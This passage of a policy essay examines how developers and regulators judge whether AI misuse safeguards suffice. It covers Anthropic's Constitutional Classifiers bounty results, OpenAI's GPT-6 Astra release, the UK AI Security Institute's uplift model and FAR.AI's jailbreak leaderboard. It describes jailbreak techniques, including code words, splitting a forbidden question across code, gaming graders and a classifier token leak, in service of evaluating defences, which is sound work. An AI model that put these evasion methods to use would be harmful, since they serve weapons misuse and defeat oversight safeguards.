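How soon this matters depends on how quickly AI tools improve. An OC3 team of ten people working for six months puts in 5 person-years, while an OC4 operation puts in 100, or 20 times as much. If AI tools doubled a team's output every year, an OC3 team would match the labour of an OC4 operation after a little over four years. If output doubled every six months, it would take just over two. A developer that started building an SL3 facility today could find that, soon after it opened, criminals had become more capable than the attackers it was designed to stop.

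This calculation exaggerates the change in one respect, because the classes differ in more than labour. An AI model can search code for flaws, but it can't provide a gang with legal cover or with an agent who has spent ten years at a chip supplier. Criminals with better tools might therefore match states at breaking into software long before they match them at bribery or wiretapping. RAND's single scale can't represent this uneven progress, because each class by definition has all the abilities of the classes below it.

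The main counter-argument is that AI helps defenders too. A developer can use the same AI tools on its own code, which outsiders usually can't see, and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. It may also have its strongest model months before the public does.

This argument may well hold for a developer that acts quickly, but finding a flaw doesn't fix it. RAND describes criminals who broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. In such cases, better tools for finding flaws would probably have helped the attackers more than the victims, who hadn't applied the fixes they already had. These tools are likely to favor defenders more in a small, isolated system, where the developer controls every program,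 than across thousands of laptops.

A standard could partly address this by specifying the attacker's tools as well as the budget. It might give the OC3 team the best AI model on public sale on the test date, and experts could rescore the 38 attacks every year on that basis. If an attack's score for OC3 rose from 1 to 2, the defence against it would move from SL4 down to SL3, and a developer that had passed the year before might fail without changing anything. Since secure buildings and chips take years to develop, developers would have to plan for the attacker they expect when the facility opens.

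## Anthropic and OpenAI: what developers have accepted as sufficient

Developers have to rely on refusals, filters and monitoring to stop customers from getting dangerous help through the ordinary product, because even perfect security for the weights would not prevent it. They have to decide before release whether these safeguards are good enough. Anthropic made this decision for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI made it for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Both published evidence for their decisions. Anthropic explained why it had set no numerical target, and OpenAI's announcement didn't include one.

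### The standard Anthropic set itself

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the level whose security standard led to the argument about insiders. ASL-3 also has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by people who can use the model but don't have its weights. Anthropic applied these protections as a precaution. It had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but it couldn't yet rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

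Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was then in force and has since been replaced, required safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. To meet its seven criteria, Anthropic had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, red-team them, fix failures quickly, monitor the system, vet any users who get fewer restrictions, and meet the same criteria on partners' platforms. The red-teaming criterion comes closest to a sufficiency threshold, but the policy did not quantify its terms. Testing had to show that attackers with "realistic" access and resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that "greatly" increased their ability to cause a catastrophe.

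Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company interpreted the standard. Anthropic would identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get such a weapon and put "significant obstacles" along those paths. It chose no number because there are no real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons, so nobody can say with confidence how much expected harm a safeguard removes. It also rejected stricter readings, which would have required it to block every path to harm or stop the main ones 100% of the time, as disproportionate. That is reasonable, but there is a wide range between "significant obstacles" and perfection, and Anthropic didn't say where in that range a safeguard would fail.

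The baseline was firmer because Anthropic fixed it at what attackers could do with the tools of 2023. Any harm beyond that counted, so a careless release by a rival couldn't lower the standard.

### Which attacks counted

Anthropic worried most about a non-expert attacker who works on a weapon for weeks or months and asks the model dozens of questions. This person can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they need a jailbreak that works nearly every time and leaves the model's knowledge intact. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak for most AI models. Anthropic's main aim was to end this for its own models.

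Anthropic said its ASL-3 measures don't aim to stop jailbreaks that unlock only a few answers, or to hide single facts that are easy to look up, such as the formula for sarin. It also named a threat that these measures cover less well, in which someone gets a good plan in one short session and carries it out without the model. Anthropic wasn't confident about how likely this was, and provisionally excluded it from the main analysis.

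The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first tests looked only for universal jailbreaks. He thought a jailbreak that answered only some of the test questions would still show "concerning gaps". Whether a partial jailbreak matters depends on the attacker. A beginner who gets six answers out of ten is probably still stuck, but a trained chemist who lacks one step needs only one answer. A search for universal jailbreaks doesn't measure how hard that answer is to get.

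### Thousands of hours of attacks

The main safeguard is a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and has a model generate example exchanges from it, including many in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic uses these examples to train one classifier that checks what the user types and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. The second can stop the answer before it is finished.

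Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first large test in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten weapons questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that an unprotected model gives. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours (the central estimate is 4,720) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six.

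However, this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which is far too much for a usable product. The researchers then built a lighter version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without classifiers. In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against this version, compared with 86% without classifiers. The human testers spent their 3,000 hours attacking only the prototype, not the later version with the low refusal rate.

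In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the work, reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours and that 339 of them got past the first question. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. Anthropic did not announce cash prizes until the third day, so some of the best entrants may not have made a serious effort before then.

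### What "none found" is worth

If the challenge had closed after five days, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that the public had spent probably more than 2,000 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week, so the system was just as strong on day six, when it failed, as it had been before.

Total hours also don't show how long each person tried. In the first test, 183 people spent 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 hours each. The four entrants who beat the public challenge needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and 50 on average. The two systems were different, and some of the early testers surely worked much longer than 26 hours. But if the average tester stops before the fastest winner would have finished, the test is weaker than its total hours suggest.

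Whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends at least as much on their skill and tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to a later system and found no universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

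The result also depends on how researchers count successes. In the first test, most of the best attacks exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. Some testers rephrased questions until they sounded innocent, and others got the model to write answers long enough to score points through length alone. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, because the classifier itself had worked, though a real attacker could have used the same fault.

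Other features of the tests made attacks easier than they would be in real life. Testers learned which of their answers had passed, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying the recipe. Even with that help, entrants in the public challenge who had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

This evidence supports the modest conclusion that people with the testers' skills, tools and pay will mostly fail to find a universal jailbreak in the time each is willing to spend. The safeguards therefore protect against a beginner working alone, who would be unlikely to put in 50 hours of skilled jailbreaking, unless someone else has already posted a universal jailbreak.

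### The 2026 classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues started from two weaknesses of the earlier filters. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask the model to assemble and answer it. An attacker could also tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that checked it without the question.

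These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a hard science exam in normal use, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one could lower the score even less.

Their remedy is an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. To save computing power, the final version first runs a lightweight check on the model's internal activity and passes only the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

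| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries sent by testers | Found per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a universal jailbreak. It has the lowest discovery rate in the table and may well be the strongest, but the test was too small to show this, and the rate depends on a single discovery. If the final version were no stronger than the previous generation, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the exchange classifier, they would find one or none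 almost half the time. This calculation treats queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because testers often send many versions of the same idea.

The low refusal rate is much better established, because Anthropic measured it on a month of real traffic. The rate is far below the prototype's 44%, and this removes the main practical objection to using such classifiers.

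### How much failure Anthropic expected

Anthropic's case for Opus 4 allowed for some classifier failures. It expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is about 36 to 73 days a year, or fewer. This is the closest its safeguards report comes to a number for tolerable failure, but it is a forecast, not a limit. If such jailbreaks turned out to be far more common, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and consider costly remedies.

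The forecast also leaves out how long each gap lasts, which matters a great deal when an attacker needs weeks of help. If 73 days a year came as 24 gaps of about three days, the attacker would keep losing access and have to start again with a new jailbreak. A single gap of 73 days would be consistent with the same forecast and could be long enough for a whole project. A limit on the longest gap would match Anthropic's threat model better.

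Anthropic's evidence on repairs suggests that most gaps in protection would be short. Researchers took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, generated variations on the attacks in the first half, and trained the classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although putting it into service could take days. The repair also raised the share of harmless questions blocked in one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. If an attack revealed a fundamental weakness, Anthropic expected a solution to take weeks or months, which would give the attacker enough time.

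Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks yield worse answers. In the public challenge, the answers that passed contained, on average, about 69% as many of the graded details as the unprotected model's answers. On one of the eight questions, they contained slightly more. As Anthropic pointed out, entrants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the 31% shortfall may be mostly because they stopped trying to improve their answers.

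The classifiers Anthropic planned to release with Opus 4 were smaller than the ones people had attacked for thousands of hours, and Anthropic had tuned them to refuse less. To compare the two systems, it ran recorded attacks from earlier testing against both. The new system blocked 98.3% and the old one 93.1%. The result is encouraging, but recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence as people do. In another test, the new system blocked 99.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, all built from the same 25 biology questions.

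### OpenAI and the word "sufficiently"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds for each main area of danger. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, another baseline with a fixed date.

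At both levels, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what this phrase means in practice. But the High standard for misuse, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on LessWrong, only repeats that safeguards "should sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The post says the suggested safeguards go in a good direction, but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

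The framework is clearer about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, and it was to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

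GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the protections, and now believes the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The September announcement gives much more detail about Astra's abilities than about its safeguards. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. In case Astra had seen those flaws in training, OpenAI then built a test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts directing the assessment, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer.

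The announcement includes one success rate for preventing misuse by people. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch requests that Astra fails to refuse. But OpenAI didn't state in the announcement what rate Astra had to reach, or list the Critical standard that the 2025 framework called for. It described new requirements for training, such as stronger isolation and more monitoring, but not the levels they had to meet, and left further test results to the model's system card, a longer technical document.

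OpenAI also relied on limiting access, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, and accounts that looked risky faced stricter refusals. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more trouble for legitimate users than it ultimately wanted. This was probably a sensible way to launch a dangerous model, but outsiders can't tell from the launch how much worse the safeguards would have had to be for OpenAI to wait longer.

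### Judgment or a number

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, in which every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, set a demanding standard. The researchers checked each company's policy for commitments matching the study's 65 criteria, scored it on each one, and recorded the quotations and reasoning behind each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best parts of all twelve would score 54%. The scores involve subjective judgment, and they measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

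Their stronger point is that outsiders can't notice if a company that names no risk tolerance accepts more risk over time. Anthropic's forecast of one day in five to ten is a partial exception, because anyone can compare a later forecast with it.

Developers have a decent case for relying on judgment. Anthropic is right that a limit on expected deaths would rest largely on guesses. A fixed target can also distort the work, because people quickly learn to satisfy a measure without doing what it was for. The testers who beat the grading with long-winded answers did this, and a company under commercial pressure could do the same. New kinds of attack can also make a numerical threshold obsolete within months.

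These arguments are much stronger against a limit on risk than against a minimum for the effort an attack takes. After the February challenge, Anthropic could have required, for example, that no skilled tester find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours. The system in the challenge would have failed, since the fastest winner needed about 33 hours. The 40-hour minimum would have been somewhat arbitrary, but Anthropic could have published it before the next test, raised it later and explained why.

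A company that judges its own safeguards can also change the commitments it judges them against. In 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the May 2025 policy didn't publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for that standard for Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. The revision may have been an improvement, but it left outsiders without a published standard for checking the claim about Opus 4.

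### What the law adds

Lawmakers in Europe and California have mostly built on the companies' own policies. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets certain criteria, but it lets them choose which levels of risk to accept.

California's SB 53 fines large developers for breaking their own policies. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and expected the state to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

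The law also misses some models with weak safeguards because it applies only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that this limit excluded DeepSeek's latest models at the time, although US government tests had found them far easier to jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, a state department must report every year on whether the limit needs to change.

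*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report from November with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the general approach. The developers have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and his co-authors argue that this produces the evidence lawmakers need to write better rules later, and that a detailed standard written too early could lock in bad rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. After finishing their work on the report, one of the writers joined Anthropic and one of the advisers, Dean Ball, joined OpenAI.

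Checking is still the weaker half. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer and his co-authors wrote that California needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also wrote that one choice California faces in implementing the law is how detailed companies' policies should be. In making that choice, the state could require developers to file, before testing begins, the result that would lead them to hold a model back. Developers would still set that threshold, but the state could see whether a model had crossed it.

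## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case: from attack effort to risk

A developer that files a pass mark before testing still has to decide what the mark should be. If finding a universal jailbreak takes forty hours, someone who gives up after an evening will fail, but someone who plans to spend a year on a weapon will barely be delayed. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute asks which safeguard measures developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. Its answer is the example safety case it wrote with outside collaborators, which is also the source of the $30,000 novice in the first section. In that safety case, Clymer and colleagues set the threshold in terms of expected harm, and use the hours needed to find a jailbreak to work out whether the safeguards meet it.

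### What the developer has to show

In the example, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could clearly help people cause a disaster if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore argues that the safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, keep the assistant's expected harm below a threshold T, which it might state in deaths or dollars a year.

Three claims support this conclusion. The assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along one path to harm. The safeguards, together with rules for responding to new jailbreaks, keep that risk below T. And the safeguards will stay in place as long as the assistant is in use.

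This order of work follows the five-step plan in the Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025. A developer describes the harm and the attackers, describes its safeguards, tests them before and after release, and then assembles the evidence into an argument.

### Measuring the effort

Experts on the chosen threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the path to harm. They hide the set from the team that builds the safeguards, which might otherwise tune the safeguards to it. Testers then try to get the assistant to answer the requests, in any order and wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. The developer then combines these curves and extends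 them beyond the hours tested.

Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells a tester when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total. A second team measures how many hours to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a tester would lose an account after every four answers, and replacing it takes eight hours, bans add two hours per answer.

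The test needs a different adjustment to account for fast repair. The hypothetical developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on jailbreaks it has found or bought. A tester with a new universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the first repair, but Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice midway through a project can't use more than three answers a day. So during the test, the developer also repairs the filters each time a tester gets three requests answered.

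### The uplift model

The developer then turns hours into harm with a calculation that Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It has seven inputs.

- a is the expected number of attempts a year. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.
- D is the expected damage from each success.
- f(t) describes how the time t that attackers are willing to spend varies among them.
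- p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds without the assistant.
- p_pre(t) is the same chance with the unprotected assistant.
- Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant.
- E(r) is the total time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests.

Threat experts estimate the first four. They base p_pre and Q on tests of what the assistant can do, and E(r) comes from the testers' curves. The risk without the assistant, the risk with the protected assistant, and the uplift U are:

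R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

In the published version, the first formula contains p_pre in place of p_none. This seems to be a misprint, since R_none is the risk with no assistant. The remaining unknown, p_post, is the chance of success with the protected assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes r requests to the unprotected assistant takes time r/Q and then has a certain chance of success. With safeguards, an attacker needs an additional time E(r) to reach the same chance, and one who gives up before then never reaches it.

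### A worked example

Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year and each success kills 100 people. The developer will accept at most 10 added deaths a year. Attackers work 40-hour weeks, and those with the unprotected assistant make one request for every four hours of work. They have no chance of success in the first four weeks, and each further week adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance.

Half the attackers are good at getting past safeguards and spend four extra hours on each request, so everything takes them twice as long. The other half spend 36 extra hours on each and take ten times as long. Attackers also differ in patience.

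| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Chance with no assistant | Chance with unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards, good evader | Chance with safeguards, poor evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 60 | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 weeks | 30 | 0 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 40 weeks | 10 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

A poor evader with 40 weeks is more likely to succeed without the assistant, so the table lists their 0.2% chance of success working alone. The published formula does not include this minimum.

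With the unprotected assistant, attackers would succeed 0.24 + 0.48 + 0.36 = 1.08 times a year on average, compared with 0.02 times without it, so the assistant adds 106 deaths a year. With the safeguards, 80 of the 100 attackers give up before the assistant's help gives them any chance of success. The expected number of successes falls to 0.18 and the added deaths to 16, which is still over the limit. If the developer improves the safeguards so that a good evader loses 16 hours per request, 95 of the 100 give up before they have any chance, and the added deaths fall to one.

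A developer that assumed a single typical attacker would have missed the problem with the weaker safeguards. The typical attacker in this example spends eight weeks and has no chance of success, while 20 patient attackers who are good at evasion account for almost all the remaining risk. A developer that assumed one of the most capable attackers would have estimated a 1.6% chance of success without learning how many such attackers there were.

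The spread still covers only novices. Including trained virologists would require different curves and a separate estimate of how many there are. Clymer and colleagues rely on the claim that no other route to harm matters. A developer that doubted this claim could repeat the calculation for other groups and add up the results.

### Noticing that the threshold is no longer met

Clymer and colleagues give the developer three rules. It may release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It must keep testers working after release, sometimes for months, and let them search the internet and buy jailbreaks as attackers would. If their results suggest that risk will exceed T, it must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

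Suppose the developer in the example releases its assistant with the stronger safeguards, and a tester later finds a method that cuts the time a good evader loses from 16 hours to four. When the developer enters the new figure, the estimate rises from one added death a year to 16 added deaths a year. The actual harm would rise more slowly because attackers need weeks to take advantage of the weakness.

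To check that a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a complete failure. Simulated attackers start at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with the unprotected assistant. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T, so a developer that acted within one month would have been in time. A month would be far too slow for harms that someone could cause within days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

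Part of this already happens. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI promises to run automated red-teaming continuously while the model is in use, and to reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks. It would still need an estimate of harm to know when a run of bad results justifies restricting access.

### Guessed numbers

Nobody knows how many people try to make a biological weapon each year. If the example used 60 attempts instead of 100, the added deaths under the weaker safeguards would fall from 16 to 9.6, and those safeguards would pass. The uplift model also uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, although a very helpful assistant might tempt more people to try. The cyberattack models by Barrett, Murray and colleagues allow for such an increase.

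Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. They acknowledge that some of their six simplifying assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. However, they list only "expert assessment" as evidence for several crucial steps, including showing that the estimates are cautious.

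The uplift model is more trustworthy for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether one passes. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every result equally, so they cancel out in a comparison. In the example, the added risk under the stronger safeguards is a sixteenth of that under the weaker ones, whether there are 100 attempts a year or five. This ratio still depends on how patient attackers are and how fast they progress, which experts also have to guess, but a developer can at least check whether different guesses would change which safeguards it chooses.

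### Testers who differ from attackers

To avoid underestimating real attackers, the hypothetical developer hires testers with a record of defeating safeguards and pays them well for each success. Testers cannot own shares in the company, because shareholders might not want to delay a release. They know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers would, and the developer replaces those who do much worse than the rest. They also have an advantage over a novice because they are told whether each answer was correct.

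These measures should produce testers who are better than the average novice at evasion. But the attackers who mattered in the example worked for 20 or 40 weeks, and few testers will work on one system for that long, so the developer has to guess how their curves would continue. Anthropic's public challenge, which nobody beat until the sixth day, shows how wrong such a guess could be. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and prefer continuous testing, which reduces the guesswork but can't provide the missing months of data before the first release.

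### Shared jailbreaks

The testers' curves show how much effort each attacker would put in if all attackers worked separately, so the curves no longer apply once someone posts a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford the price. But a jailbreak that stays public for a while can still add more risk than everything else.

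Suppose a jailbreak is available on one day in ten, which is within the range that Anthropic forecast for Opus 4. If harm is proportional to the days of access, the stronger safeguards in the example allow 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 106, or about 11.5 added deaths a year. This exceeds the limit of 10, even though the testers' curves are unchanged. The estimate is too high if each jailbreak is available only briefly. It could also be too low, because the simulation of a sudden failure assumes that the number of attempts stays the same after a jailbreak appears, but a well-publicised one might attract people who would never have looked for their own.

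### A tolerance from elsewhere

T has to come from a decision about acceptable risk, such as the NRC's comparison of reactor accidents with everyday dangers, because the calculation can't supply it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer turn the risk levels in its own safety policy into numbers. The protected assistant should then pose about as much risk as a less capable assistant that the policy would allow without safeguards. This makes the standard consistent, but it carries over any mistake the developer made in deciding what to allow.

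U also has a moving baseline because it is the difference from a world without the assistant. An equally capable rival with no safeguards would raise p_none to match p_pre and reduce U to zero. Calculating R_none for a fixed date, as Anthropic did for Opus 4, would avoid this problem.

### How long the Institute's testers needed

The Institute also measures the effort its own experts need to find universal jailbreaks. It first published a comparison in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which does not name the two systems compared. More recent figures come from news coverage and from the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card.

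| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, released 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours, with a newly developed jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Found in every round of tests before launch, sometimes within hours |

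The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the change from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That is accurate for these two systems, but the Institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. It often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In one public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance.

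Davies, who leads the Institute's red team and co-wrote the safety case, reports in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has broken every model it tested, though this has become much harder. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, likewise says the Institute found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it examined. The Institute later also jailbroke Fable 5 within days, though Anthropic did not count that jailbreak as universal.

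Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but in the uplift model it might achieve little alone. Suppose every attacker in the invented example were as good as the Institute's experts, and one jailbreak kept working for the whole project. Seven hours is about 2% of an eight-week project, so the assistant would still add about 104 deaths a year, compared with 106 without safeguards. If the developer repaired the filter after every three answers, and each new jailbreak took another seven hours, the figure would fall to about 51. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, which would lower both figures. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how much longer, and the Institute hasn't published a measurement of that.

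The hours also don't measure whether the answers would help anyone. The Institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. A refusal rate, such as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, is even harder to use in the uplift model because it doesn't measure how long an attacker must keep trying. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations towards a standard for comparing safeguards across companies.

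The unit for measuring attack effort may also need to change. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the Institute introduced an automated attack in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As attacks become more automated, hours of human effort will capture less of their cost, which is one reason to measure that cost in dollars, as FAR.AI does.

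The tests of GPT-5.5 also show that a developer may change its safeguards after they are tested, which is a practical problem for any safety case. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not check the final ones because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided. Clymer and colleagues require the tested safeguards to be no stronger than those in use. The six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before OpenAI's updates, and the Institute had no figure for the ones protecting the public version.

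## FAR.AI's Minimal Standard: resisting attacks already known

The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case gives a developer a threshold in expected harm, but only after someone has guessed how many attackers there are and how long they will persist. FAR.AI avoided these guesses by setting a much lower bar. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published at the end of July 2026, is only that a model should withstand attacks that are easy to find and that other developers already block. It does not define how robust a model must be to count as safe.

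To meet the standard set out in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a model must not reliably give working help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons in response to any known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks it lists. Passing doesn't prove that a model is secure, but a model that fails is behind the state of the art, because its developer could have used defences that competitors already run and have described publicly. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

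### How the test works

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from published papers, public code and online forums. The blocks combine into more than 100 million attacks, each a template that can hold any harmful request. The testers drew 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from blocks that tend to work.

The testers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all of the requests, even though the testers tried each one ten times. Claude Fable 5 helped with none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15.

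Combining every attack with every request would take 540,000 prompts per model, so the testers filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

1. The testers try the attack on 8 requests from the domain, and it must succeed on at least 4.
2. They try it on 24 new requests, and it must succeed on at least half.
3. They try it on all 72, and it counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75%, or 54 of them.

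The first stage removes most weak attacks with little effort. If requests are independent, an attack that works 20% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing this stage, compared with 97% for one that works 75% of the time.

### What the graders miss

Three automated graders score each answer on compliance, relevance, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. An answer counts as a success only if all three scores are high enough. FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers by hand and then reviewed the disagreements. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

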